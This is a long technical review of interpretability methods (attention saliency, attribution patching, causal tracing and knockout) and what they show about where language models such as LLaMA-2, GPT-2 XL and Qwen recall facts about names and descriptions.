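Finally, Lin and colleagues plot normalised scores, or "relative intensities". If each score is divided by the sum of the two, scores of 0.05 for names and 0.03 for descriptions become 62.5% and 37.5%, and so do scores of 0.0005 and 0.0003. Such a plot can show which group scores higher within a layer, but the curves may be far apart even at a layer that hardly affects the answer.

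### What the score leaves out

A negative product means that the attention lowers the loss and so helps the model produce the target token, while a positive product means that it raises the loss. The saliency formula takes the absolute value, which removes this distinction. In a description-to-name question, the name with the highest score could therefore be a wrong option that draws the model away from the correct letter. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) uses the sign of a similar gradient to separate supportive heads from harmful ones, and *Grad-SAM* (2022) keeps only attention that would increase the model's score for its prediction.

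The slope describes the effect of a very small change in a weight, but removing the weight altogether can be a large change. This difference matters most when the model is confident. The slope of the loss with respect to the target token's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability of that token. At p = 0.5 the slope is −0.5, but at p = 0.99 it is only −0.01. All tokens in a question where p = 0.99 will tend to get low scores, even if removing the name would make the answer wrong. An average of raw scores over many questions therefore depends more on the questions the model is unsure about.

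The estimate assumes that the other attention weights stay the same. But if a researcher blocks a token before the softmax, the remaining weights grow so that they again sum to one. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much this can matter. A head gives three positions weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values there are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If the output itself is the quantity of interest, weight times gradient is 0.5 for each of the first two positions. But blocking either one moves its weight to the other, so the output stays at 1 unless both are blocked.

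They derive the general case from the slope with respect to a_j, the attention score of position j before the softmax:

∂z/∂a_j = s_j · Σ s_k (g_j − g_k), summed over all other positions k

Here z is the logit of the answer, s_k is an attention weight and g_k is the slope of z with respect to that weight. If the positions that receive most of the attention have similar slopes, their differences are close to zero, and so is the slope for a_j, even when g_j is large. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they tested, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. The two tokens of a name could easily be such a case, since both may carry information about the same person. Saliency and attention knockout can then give different results for one of those tokens even if both are calculated correctly.

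Taking gradients through the softmax also causes problems when attention weights are close to 0 or 1. The softmax is almost flat there, so *AtP* (2024) found that gradient estimates for queries and keys miss many real effects. It instead recalculates the attention weights and multiplies their change by the gradient on the weights, which the saliency score already uses. But the saliency score still depends on the weights in the current run, so a token that receives almost no attention gets almost no score. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small weight α becomes large only after the attention score before the softmax changes by about log(1/α), which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001.

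I_l(t,k) measures only the information that the answer position receives directly from position k in layer l. If information from a name arrives through an option letter or a punctuation mark, the score is credited to that token instead of the name. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes this effect in models that answer questions about images. When the question came last in the prompt, blocking the answer position from attending to the question lowered accuracy only from 58.8% to 53.2%, partly because tokens in between already carried the question's content.

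The saliency formula contains only attention weights, so it doesn't measure the work of MLP layers directly. If an MLP layer adds "Apple" to the state at "Beats Music", this affects the score only when a later head copies from that position. A high score there could mean either that the head copied a recalled fact or that it copied the name for the model to use later.

### Comparisons with real interventions

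Researchers have tested the same kind of estimate more thoroughly on whole heads and neurons. Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing an internal activation a with a + δ, where the new value usually comes from a run on a different input. The estimate is the gradient times δ. If δ is −a, the activation becomes zero and the estimate is again minus the activation times the gradient. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reported an early comparison in which the estimates correlated only weakly with the measured effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large.

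Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analysed where the error comes from:

error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. They found that the main source of error is the nonlinear response of the rest of the network, not the component being replaced. This should also apply to the saliency score, because a head's output changes in exact proportion to each attention weight when the others are fixed, so any error must arise later in the network.

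The error depended strongly on the task. On factual prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, the estimates for the five components with the largest real effects were off by an average of 53% of the range of real effects. On two other tasks, identifying a name in a sentence and completing a number so that it is greater than an earlier one, the error was about 20%. A second-order correction in five steps reduced those errors to 3.5% and 6.5%, but the error on factual prompts only fell to 49%. In the four other models tested on factual prompts, the uncorrected error ranged from 42% to 69%.

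The estimated ranking of components can be more accurate than the estimated sizes of their effects. For Gemma-2-2B on factual prompts, the rank correlation between estimated and real effects was 0.72, although the error for the top five components was 52%. Individual components can still be far out of place, such as a GPT-2 head that had the seventh-largest real effect on the name task but ranked 27th in the estimates. Zhang and Wang did not test individual attention weights, and on factual prompts they replaced one token with a random one instead of removing attention. Their error rates therefore cannot be applied directly to S_nt and S_dt, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences between the two.

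A method more similar to the saliency score has done reasonably well. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) score each input token by the dot product in the chain-rule equation above, with softened attention weights and without negative values. They tested the scores in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B by randomly blanking out input tokens with probabilities based on those scores. When they removed high-scoring tokens, their method had the best average result of the nine they compared on both models, at 0.919 and 0.520, against 0.779 and 0.499 for random scores. When they kept those tokens and removed others, it beat random scores on average, but several other methods did better. The tasks were classification and open-ended writing, not factual recall.

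How accurate a method looks also depends on the intervention it is tested against. Edin and colleagues modified the gradients to allow for components that compensate for each other. This raised the average score from 0.93 to 2.13 on a benchmark that checks how well the selected parts of a model reproduce its behaviour. Zhang and Wang found the same modification less accurate than ordinary gradients on 12 of 13 tasks. On factual prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, the error was 71% with the modified gradients and 53% with ordinary ones. However, Zhang and Wang changed one component at a time, while the modified gradients are meant to predict the effect of changing several together. Removing all the tokens of a name or description together is the more relevant test for comparing names with descriptions.

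## Names against descriptions in LLaMA-2

Lin and colleagues used saliency scores to compare how much the answer position draws on names and on descriptions when a multiple-choice question contains both. They tested the chat versions of LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, before and after finetuning on the invented celebrities.

### Questions with a one-letter answer

The original models answered questions about the 149 real celebrities, each of whom has one description. James Cameron, for example, is the "director of Titanic and Avatar". Lin and colleagues first made sure that every model could name all 149 people when given their descriptions in open questions. If the models prefer names on this set, then, it is not because they can't link the descriptions to the names.

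Varying the prompts and the options produced 5,900 inputs, about 40 per celebrity. The finetuned models answered 2,400 inputs about the invented people. Inputs about the same person share a name and a description, so they are far from independent, and the number of celebrities, 149, is closer to the real sample size than 5,900.

The saliency score requires a fixed answer position, here the last token of the input, so the model had to begin its reply with the letter of its chosen option. The prompt told it to answer with a letter, listed four options in the form "A : J.K. Rowling." and ended with "Here is my answer:". To check that this worked, Lin and colleagues compared only the first token of each reply with the correct letter. LLaMA-2 7B was right on 94.3% of name-to-description questions and 95.6% of description-to-name questions, and LLaMA-2 13B on 99.7% and 99.8%.

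A correct answer to some of these questions does not show that the model recalled the fact being tested. In one example, the options for the author of the Harry Potter series are J.K. Rowling, Thomas Edison, Cristiano Ronaldo and Marie Antoinette. Rowling is the only one known as a writer, so her occupation alone is enough to identify the right option.

### Scores in each layer

Lin and colleagues compared the score for names, S_nt, with the score for descriptions, S_dt, at every layer. Both scores are per-token averages, and for questions with four candidates, they used the highest score. Names scored well above descriptions in the middle and later layers of both original models, for both types of question.

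The finetuned models gave similar results on the invented people. On name-to-description questions, descriptions sometimes scored higher than names in the first few layers, but names soon scored higher. Lin and colleagues attribute the descriptions' early lead to the four descriptions being closer to the answer position than the name.

They also plotted scores token by token for people the model had learned description first. High scores fell much more on the names in the multiple-choice question than in the open question. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because an open question that gives only a description contains no name to score.

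Lin and colleagues conclude that the model uses names to trigger recall. They point out that names score higher than descriptions in the middle layers, where earlier research located factual recall in the MLPs. They also think the scores explain why the finetuned models fail on people whose descriptions came before their names in the training data.

The curves for the finetuned models do not test this explanation, because they average over people learned in either order. Separate curves for each order could show whether names lead by as much when the model fails. If they do, that would fit the thinking bias but also mean that a high score for names does not indicate successful recall.

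Plotting separate curves would also require specifying which letter the loss refers to. This hardly matters for the original models, which nearly always choose the correct letter. But a finetuned model that answers at chance usually chooses a wrong letter, so the gradient for the correct letter measures what would affect an answer the model did not give, while the gradient for the chosen letter measures what affected its mistake.

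### Features of the questions that favour one group

Several features of the questions and the scoring could raise one group's score regardless of where recall starts. The table shows which group each feature favours.

| Feature | Name-to-description questions | Description-to-name questions |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the answer position | Descriptions | Names |
| Highest of four scores counts | Descriptions | Names |
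| Later text can take in earlier text | Descriptions | Names |
| Model reads options at the line breaks after them | Names | Descriptions |
| Scores are averages per token | Names | Names |

In description-to-name questions, the four names are the options and come last, so their higher scores are unsurprising. In name-to-description questions, the four descriptions come last, but names still score higher in the middle and later layers, so neither distance nor the number of candidates can explain that result.

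Lin and colleagues also tried averaging the four candidates' scores, which should shrink the names' lead in description-to-name questions and widen it in name-to-description questions. Reporting the two question types separately would show how much of the lead comes from using the maximum score.

Text order matters because a name that follows a description can absorb the description's content. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested how much models rely on this. They gave 21 decoder-only models, including LLaMA-3 models, reading tests in which a passage came before the question and four options. When they blocked the option tokens from attending to the passage, average accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%, even though the answer position could still attend to the passage. For the LLaMA models, it fell by 25.3 percentage points.

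They also placed the passage after the options, so that the states at the options could not contain anything from it. Accuracy was then 54.5%, nearly the same as with no passage. They then inserted the option states from the passage-first prompt into the middle and later layers, which raised accuracy to 60.5%. Those states evidently contained information from the passage that helped the models answer.

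A description of a celebrity is much shorter than these passages, so LLaMA-2 may depend less on this absorption in Lin and colleagues' questions. But the possibility still makes the description-to-name result ambiguous. The model could have recalled Rowling from the description and then found her name among the options, in which case the answer position would read from the names even though recall started from the description.

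In a name-to-description question, the mask prevents this absorption. The state at "Rowling" can include information from the instructions and the question so far, but not from any of the four descriptions. A high score there shows that the answer position uses something the model derived from the name without information from the options.

That information could be the name itself rather than a recalled description. Any method of answering a name-to-description question needs the name, even if all the recall starts from the descriptions. For example, the model could identify a person from each of the four descriptions and compare those people with the one in the question, but the answer position would still need the information that the question is about Rowling.

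Lin and colleagues could have checked whether averaging per token favours names, because their very long invented names are about as long as the descriptions. They report the accuracy of models trained on these names, but not saliency scores.

It would also help to know how high a name scores when it is irrelevant to the question. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* stress-tested seven popular methods for scoring input tokens and found that they consistently gave irrelevant text non-trivial importance. A researcher could add a sentence mentioning an unrelated person to Lin and colleagues' prompts and subtract that name's score from the other names' scores. An irrelevant description of similar length would provide the same baseline for descriptions.

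### How the model arrives at a letter

The model has to produce a letter, but neither S_nt nor S_dt includes the option letters. In Lin and colleagues' prompts, each letter comes before its option, so the state at "A" cannot contain anything about the text of option A. The first position that can combine the letter with the whole option is the punctuation or line break after the option, which is also outside both groups.

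*Listening to the Wise Few* (Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2024) found attention heads that use this position. For each head, the researchers compared the query at the last token with the key at the line break after each option, leaving out the rotation LLaMA uses to encode token position. They counted how often the best-matching option was correct. In LLaMA-2 7B, two heads in layer 14 stood out across datasets. In LLaMA-3.1 8B, the most stable heads were in layers 12 to 21, and accuracy fell to near chance when the researchers set the outputs of all these selecting heads to zero.

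Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, studied what such heads do when a misleading passage makes a model change its answer. In LLaMA-3, a single head in layer 17 had the strongest effect. It copies whichever option it attends to, and its attention depends largely on one direction in the states at the end of each option. Inserting only this head's attention pattern from a run without the misleading passage into a run with it raised the probability of the correct answer by 42.1 percentage points, compared with 47.3 for replacing the head's whole output. Heads in earlier layers had already changed the option states that determine where this head attends.

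If LLaMA-2 handles the celebrity questions the same way, the answer position gets much of the decisive information from line breaks. An option can then determine the answer even though its own words score low. In name-to-description questions, the options are descriptions, so this would lower the score for descriptions and could partly explain why names score higher. In description-to-name questions, it would lower the score for names instead. Scoring the line breaks separately would show how much information passes through them.

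Models also settle on the answer letter at a similar depth to where names lead descriptions. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) ran the same question twice with the correct option in different places, then copied the state at the answer position from one run into the other, one layer at a time. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying the state from layer 24 was enough to switch the predicted letter. Across the models they studied, including LLaMA-3.1 8B, they trace the choice to attention in one to three middle layers. Later layers mainly make the chosen letter more probable.

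In one of their tasks, the prompt contains the sentence "Corn is yellow", asks what colour corn is and lists four colours, so the model doesn't need to recall any facts. Layer 24 of Olmo was decisive on this task and also on HellaSwag, where the model must choose the most plausible continuation of a text. Strong information flow to the answer position in the middle and later layers can therefore come from choosing an option, without any factual recall.

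The same idea could serve as a simple control for the LLaMA-2 measurement if a researcher put "J.K. Rowling is the author of the Harry Potter fantasy series" at the start of the prompt and then asked the usual question. If names still led by as much, their lead would probably reflect the multiple-choice format. A smaller lead would suggest that part of the original lead came from recalling the fact.

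### An experiment to locate the start of recall

In their NeurIPS slides, Lin and colleagues list two kinds of proof for the thinking bias: the facts that models write out before answering, and the saliency scores. Neither tests whether changing the model's internal computation changes the answer. For example, they did not block the route from names to the answer.

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, ran this kind of blocking test on Laya, a small model that chooses among options. Each option has a name, such as "billing", and a description of what belongs under it. They moved the names onto the wrong descriptions to see whether the model followed the names or the descriptions. One finetuned version chose the option with the right name 66.9% of the time. Blocking attention to the names in layers 14 to 17 of 28 reduced this to 16.2%, while accuracy on questions with the original names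 barely changed, from 90.3% to 90.0%. Blocking attention to the question, the other options or the text to be classified had no effect.

Laya reads text in both directions, and its questions do not require recalling facts about people, so the result is little evidence about LLaMA-2. But the experiment's design is useful because it compares the blocked route with other routes and checks that the model can still do its normal task. The experiment also shows why measuring attention is a poor substitute for blocking routes. The amount of attention to names predicted fairly well which layers mattered (a rank correlation of 0.73), but not which heads mattered (0.01).

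In LLaMA-2, blocking attention from the answer position to the names would show whether this direct route matters. It would not show where recall starts, because the model needs the name to answer a name-to-description question, however it finds the answer. To find where recall starts, a researcher has to remove what the model recalls at a position while keeping the person's identity and the meaning of the words there.

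The MLP layers offer a way to attempt this, because they can add stored facts to the state at a name or description. The experiment would use the real celebrities, since the original models can get from their descriptions to their names and probably also from their names to their descriptions. It would have three steps:

1. Block attention between the names and the descriptions, so that neither group's states can contain the other. The answer position and the line breaks can still read both.
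2. Replace the MLP outputs at the name tokens with their average over many other names, over a range of layers. In a separate run, do the same at the description tokens.
3. Measure how far the logit of the correct letter exceeds the logits of the other three. Accuracy starts near 100%, so it could hide a large change.

If recall starts from names, replacing the MLP outputs at the names should do much more damage than replacing them at the descriptions, in both types of question. If it starts from descriptions, the opposite should happen. If neither replacement does much damage, the model probably recalls the fact later, for example at the answer position after an attention head has copied the name there.

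The replacement might also prevent the model from recognizing the name, since the model may need its MLP layers to combine "J.K." and "Rowling" into one person. A question such as "Which option is J.K. Rowling?" can test for this, because it requires recognizing her but recalling no facts about her. For descriptions, the model could be asked to match "the author of the Harry Potter fantasy series" with a paraphrase. Only damage beyond that seen on these control questions would count as lost recall. The researcher should also replace MLP outputs at the same number of instruction tokens, to measure how much replacing any tokens' outputs affects the answers.

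The invented people allow a further test because the researcher knows which link the model learned. The model's accuracy is near chance when it has to choose the names of people whose descriptions came before their names in training. If the names keep the model from using a link it otherwise could, blocking attention from the answer position to the names in some middle layers should raise this accuracy. The model could still select an option through the line breaks.

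Khan and colleagues found a comparable effect in two versions of Laya that they had trained to ignore misleading names. These versions followed the name in only 11% and 16% of cases, but in between 56% and 58% when the researchers blocked attention to the descriptions. The models could still use the names, but the descriptions had outweighed them.

A similar rise in LLaMA-2 would be strong evidence for the thinking bias, because damage alone should not make the model better at choosing the right person. Accuracy that stayed at chance would be harder to interpret. The model may never retrieve the name from the description in a multiple-choice question, whether or not the names compete with the description.

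## Restoring corrupted states in GPT, LLaMA and Qwen models

Causal tracing changes a model's internal states and measures the effect on its answer directly, whereas saliency scores estimate how the answer would change if the model lost some of its attention. A researcher adds noise to the subject tokens so that the model loses the answer, then restores one state at a time from a run without noise. If restoring a state brings back much of the answer, that state carries information the noise destroyed. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to GPT-2 XL and proposed that MLP layers recall facts at the last subject token. Later experiments on LLaMA and Qwen models support part of that account, but the results depend on how the researcher corrupts the input and how many layers they restore at once.

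### Clean, corrupted and restored runs

One of Meng and colleagues' prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". They run the model on it three times:

1. In the clean run, they save the state at every position and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens, "Space Needle". The model then processes the prompt as usual, but gives "Seattle" a lower probability.
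3. In the restored run, they start from the same noisy embeddings, but overwrite the state at one position in one layer with the saved clean state. The remaining layers continue from there.

If P is the probability of the correct answer, then

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

If "Seattle" has a probability of 60% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 35% after one state is restored, the total effect is 50 percentage points and the indirect effect of that state is 25 points. Restoring it therefore recovers half of the probability lost to the noise. Repeating the restoration run for every position and layer gives a map of indirect effects for one prompt. Averaging such maps over many facts gives the average indirect effect.

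The noise has to be strong enough to stop the model from predicting the correct answer. Meng and colleagues used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings, and drew ten noise samples for each prompt. With noise of one standard deviation, the total effect was so small that there was little to restore.

The architecture determines some parts of the map. Because of the causal mask, noise on the subject cannot change the states before it, so restoring those states does nothing. Restoring the last layer's state at the answer position always returns the clean prediction, because the model computes its prediction from that state alone. A researcher can learn about a particular model only from the effects of restoring the other states.

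The result also depends on what the researcher restores. The state after layer l is a running sum, so restoring it brings back everything the layers up to l added at that position. Restoring the output of one MLP layer brings back only one term of that sum. In GPT-2 XL, restoring a single term had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers together and plotted the result at the middle of this window.

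### The 2022 result for GPT-2 XL

The tracing experiment used 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The correct token had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run, and the reported total effect is 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state at the last subject token, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points on average, almost half of the total.

At the subject's last token, restoring a window of ten MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring ten attention layers recovered 1.6. At the answer position, attention had more effect than the MLP layers, peaking around layer 32. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers retrieve properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers then copies these properties to the answer position. They call these MLP layers "middle", while Choe and colleagues call the same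 region "early". In GPT-2 XL, it lies about a third of the way up.

Meng and colleagues then tested whether the MLP layers were necessary for this effect, using a method known as severing. They again restored a clean state at the last subject token, but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of it. Freezing the attention outputs did not cause this change. Evidently, the low-layer states need further MLP processing at that token before later positions can use them, and this processing is complete by the higher layers.

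The MLP layers could be recalling "Seattle", but they could instead be combining "Space" and "Needle" into a representation of one landmark. The noise destroys the identity of the subject, so restoring any clean state that identifies the Space Needle can bring back "Seattle" if the model can look up the city at a later position. Either process would therefore produce a strong effect at the last subject token and make the low-layer states depend on the MLP layers that follow.

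Sometimes an earlier subject token matters more than the last one. When GPT-2 XL named the maker of Windows Media Player, the strong effects were at "Windows" rather than "Player". When the question was where Madame de Montesson died, the title "Madame" mattered most, which suggests that a model can reach some correct answers without recalling the fact.

Meng and colleagues found the same two sites in GPT-J and in GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters. In both models, attention in the first layers at the last subject token had more effect than in GPT-2 XL. The researchers suggest that a model with fewer layers has to gather the parts of a name within one or two layers.

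### Seventeen models from four families

Choe and colleagues repeated the restoration experiment on 17 GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They tested each model on 100 facts that it completed correctly, sampled from Meng and colleagues' CounterFact dataset. The DeepSeek models are LLaMA and Qwen models that the company DeepSeek trained further to imitate its reasoning model R1.

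In the GPT and LLaMA models, the largest effects at the last subject token were in early MLP layers. In the Qwen models, early attention layers also had large effects there, and Choe and colleagues see attention as the main site in the smaller Qwen models they present in detail. The DeepSeek models based on Qwen also had strong early attention effects, while the one based on LLaMA did not, so whatever causes the difference apparently persists through further training.

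In GPT-2 Large, unlike the rest of its family, early attention layers also contributed strongly. Meng and colleagues' explanation for GPT-J cannot hold in general, because GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and LLaMA-3.2 3B showed no clear attention effect at this position despite having fewer layers.

Choe and colleagues then used severing to check these results. To find out whether the effects were spread over many layers or concentrated in a few, they computed the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality:

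G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Eᵢ − Eⱼ| / (2L · Σᵢ Eᵢ)

Here Eᵢ is the normalised average indirect effect of layer i, and L is the number of layers. If four layers have equal effects, G is 0. If one of the four has all the effect, G is 0.75, the highest possible value for four layers. In the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the attention effects were concentrated in the fourth layer, while GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2 1B had more even distributions. Severing the most concentrated layers reduced the average indirect effect by the following percentages:

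| Model | MLP severed | Attention severed |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 89.40 | 10.82 |
| GPT-2 XL | 69.52 | 31.32 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 83.55 | 8.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 83.60 | −0.14 |

In LLaMA-3.2 1B, both restoration and severing indicate that early MLP layers matter most. The two methods give different results for Qwen. Restoring early attention outputs recovered much of the answer, but severing them removed only 8.25% of the effect, less than in LLaMA, so the two families would look the same if judged by severing alone.

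Choe and colleagues attribute the disagreement to alternative routes through attention, since one attention layer can supply information that another loses. A simpler reason why severing attention has little effect is that the experiment restores the state only at the last subject token, leaving the other subject tokens noisy. Attention at the last token therefore reads mostly noisy information from the rest of the name, and swapping its output for the fully corrupted version changes little. An MLP layer reads only the restored state, so severing it does far more damage. The same imbalance affects Meng and colleagues' comparison of MLP and attention layers in GPT-2 XL. Severing is therefore a weak test of attention in any model when the name has several tokens.

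### Removing layers instead of restoring them

To settle the disagreement, Choe and colleagues ran a knockout test in which they set the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in five consecutive layers, without adding noise. They then counted how many of the model's 50 most likely next tokens resembled words that often occur with the subject in Wikipedia. A token counted if its similarity to one of these words, measured with a separate language model, was at least 0.7.

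Knocking out early MLP layers greatly reduced the count in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2 1B. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, knocking out early attention layers also caused a large drop. Choe and colleagues consider this test more reliable than severing and conclude that Qwen recalls facts mainly in early attention layers.

LLaMA-3.2 3B resembled the other LLaMA models under restoration and severing, but in the knockout test its count dropped clearly when early attention layers were missing. LLaMA-3.1 8B behaved like GPT-2 XL in the same test. The LLaMA models therefore agree under only two of the three methods, and Choe and colleagues give no specific reason for the 3B model's different result. One of the Qwen-based DeepSeek models, with 7 billion parameters, gave inconsistent results.

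Besides changing states in the opposite direction from restoration, the knockout test measures how many related words are among the model's candidates, while restoration measures the probability of one correct answer. For the Space Needle, both "tower" and "Seattle" might count as related. The similarity threshold is also rough, since it accepts "combat" and "fight" at 0.71 but rejects "movie" and "cinema" at 0.68. Five layers make up almost a third of LLaMA-3.2 1B, but only a tenth of GPT-2 XL.

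Removing early attention at the last subject token can also prevent the model from combining the tokens of a name. Without it, the state at "Needle" may lack information from "Space", and the model would then fail to retrieve facts about the landmark, wherever they are stored. Choe and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the restoration experiment with 100 prompts whose subjects were single tokens. Early attention still had stronger effects in Qwen-2.5 1.5B than in the GPT models, so combining tokens cannot be the whole explanation. However, they did not use these prompts to repeat the knockout test, which they mainly rely on.

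Knockout can understate a component's importance too, because later components may partly compensate for the one removed, an effect known as self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that self-repair can also mislead researchers about what the removed component did.

### Newer traces of LLaMA and Qwen

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced fewer models but used more facts for each. They used the instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and started with 1,209 facts, keeping those that each model answered correctly. Because the total effect varies between models, they divided the indirect effect by the total effect for each fact before averaging. A value of 100% means that the restoration fully recovered the clean prediction.

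In both models, Park and Jo found the main early site in MLP layers at the last subject token. Qwen also had an early attention site, but they describe it as secondary. This supports Choe and colleagues' claim that early attention has more effect in Qwen than in LLaMA, but not their claim that it takes over the role of the MLP layers. The two papers differ in sample size and in the exact models. Park and Jo also restored ten layers at a time, which can make a broad but weak MLP effect look strong.

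Park and Jo also checked whether the location of the peak effect depended on how confident the model was. For each model, they sorted the facts into three groups by the clean probability of the answer. In LLaMA-3 8B, the peak effect was 72.6% in the least confident group, 65.4% in the middle group and 85.9% in the most confident group. In Qwen2.5 7B, it was 72.0%, 68.9% and 77.0%. The peak stayed in the same region in every group, so a difference in confidence between two models should not by itself move it.

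In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-2 7B and 13B, Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. They also added noise to the subject, but estimated the effects of restoration from gradients, using 100 correctly answered questions per model. In all five models, early MLP layers and early attention layers both scored highly at the subject tokens, so by this measure the role of early attention is not unique to Qwen. These estimates are less precise than actual restoration because, as Zhang and Wang found, they can be far off on factual prompts. The scores were also combined across all subject tokens, which would hide any difference between attention's role at the first token of a name and its role at the last.

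Venhoff and colleagues then intervened directly in three LLaVA models, which add image input to LLaMA models. When a question shows a picture of a landmark instead of naming it, these models often fail to recall a fact that the original LLaMA model can recall from the name. They took the early MLP outputs at the subject tokens from the LLaMA model, which had processed the name, and inserted them into the LLaVA model. On questions that only the LLaMA model had answered correctly, this corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the outputs at random positions.

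This is good evidence that early MLP outputs in LLaMA models carry information useful for recall, although that information could again be the landmark's identity rather than the fact. Part of the advantage over random positions also comes from selection, because Venhoff and colleagues used a gradient estimate to choose the position where the insertion would most favour the LLaMA model's prediction.

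Gradient estimates can still capture the overall pattern accurately. Park and Jo studied LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, two diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. They multiplied each MLP layer's output by the gradient and compared the averages with the tracing results. The rank correlation across layers was 0.90 in LLaDA and 0.98 in Dream. Averaging over many facts and over ten-layer windows probably removes much of the error that affects single components.

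### Noise or a different subject

Gaussian noise produces embeddings that did not occur in training. A researcher can avoid this by replacing the subject with another one. For example, they can change "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in" and then restore states from the Eiffel Tower prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compared the two methods in GPT-2 XL on 145 such prompt pairs. With noise, restoring the MLP outputs at the last subject token gave a clear peak around layer 16. With a different subject, the peak was a fifth to a half as high and hardly stood out from the neighbouring layers.

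The two methods also test different things. Noise leaves the model unable to identify the subject, so the restored state has to bring that subject back. When the subject is instead replaced with the Colosseum, the model recognises the replacement, and the restored state has to outweigh facts that favour "Rome". A lower peak does not show that the MLP layers play no part in recall, and the paper does not call the results with noise illusory.

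There is some evidence that noise disrupts more than the information it is meant to remove. In a smaller GPT-2 model, certain heads copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the answer position. On clean prompts, these heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. When noise was added to the repeated name, they gave the correct name 0.26 and the other name 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that guide them fully repaired the prediction when the name had been changed, but was much less effective when noise had been added. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead replaces the subject with a value found by optimisation, and reports that this locates the relevant components more precisely than noise does.

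The choice of measure can change which subject token appears to matter more. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* summed the effects over all layers in GPT-2 XL and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens. When the paper corrupted the subject with noise, the ratio was 1.74 for the probability of the answer but 0.77 for the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, so the last subject token was ahead only by the first measure. When it substituted a different subject, the ratios were 4.33 and 1.22, so the last subject token was ahead by both. Choe and colleagues used noise and probability, and examined mainly the last subject token.

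### Noise on the relation tokens

All these experiments corrupt the subject. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds noise to the relation tokens instead, such as "is a citizen of" in "Marco Reus is a citizen of". It then restores MLP and attention outputs as before, using 1,000 facts for GPT-2 XL.

The peak moved to the last relation token. Averaged over layers, the indirect effect there was 2.23 percentage points in GPT-2 XL and 3.15 in GPT-J, compared with 0.04 at the last subject token in both models. Llama-2 7B had the same pattern but with tiny effects of 0.06 points at the last relation token and 0.01 at the last subject token. The effects may be this small because the noise hardly changed the answer, or because restoring any single window of outputs could not repair it. Either way, the evidence for Llama-2 is much weaker than for the GPT models.

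When the relation is corrupted, restoring the subject's states has little effect, mostly because of the causal attention mask. If "is a citizen of" comes after "Marco Reus", noise on the relation cannot change the subject's states. They are the same in the clean and corrupted runs, so restoring them has no effect, even if the model recalls every fact about Reus there. Small effects are possible only in prompts that put part of the relation before the subject, such as "The mother tongue language of Isabelle Breitman is".

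The last relation token has a further advantage in these prompts because it is also the answer position, so its states feed directly into the prediction. It is also the only position that can attend to the whole relation. The low values for the other relation tokens are more informative, because the mask does not force them to be low. In GPT-2 XL, the first and middle relation tokens reached only 0.06 points each. The meaning of the relation seems to take effect only at the last token, or at least no other single position is enough to restore it.

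Liu and colleagues also projected the state at the last relation token onto the vocabulary to see what it contains. For "Evan Dimas Darmono is a native speaker of", the top tokens in layer 35 of GPT-2 XL included "English", "Arabic", "Sanskrit" and "Italian". These are possible answers to any question about a native language and aren't specific to this person. Across 1,000 prompts, the share of such words rose until layer 36 and then levelled off. It fell much further when they blocked the MLP layers at this position than when they blocked attention. The relation thus appears to make a certain kind of answer more likely. This also involves MLP layers, but at a different position from those in the subject experiments.

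A single trace can only find effects at or after the tokens it corrupts, so a researcher comparing names with descriptions this way would have to corrupt each group in turn and swap their order.

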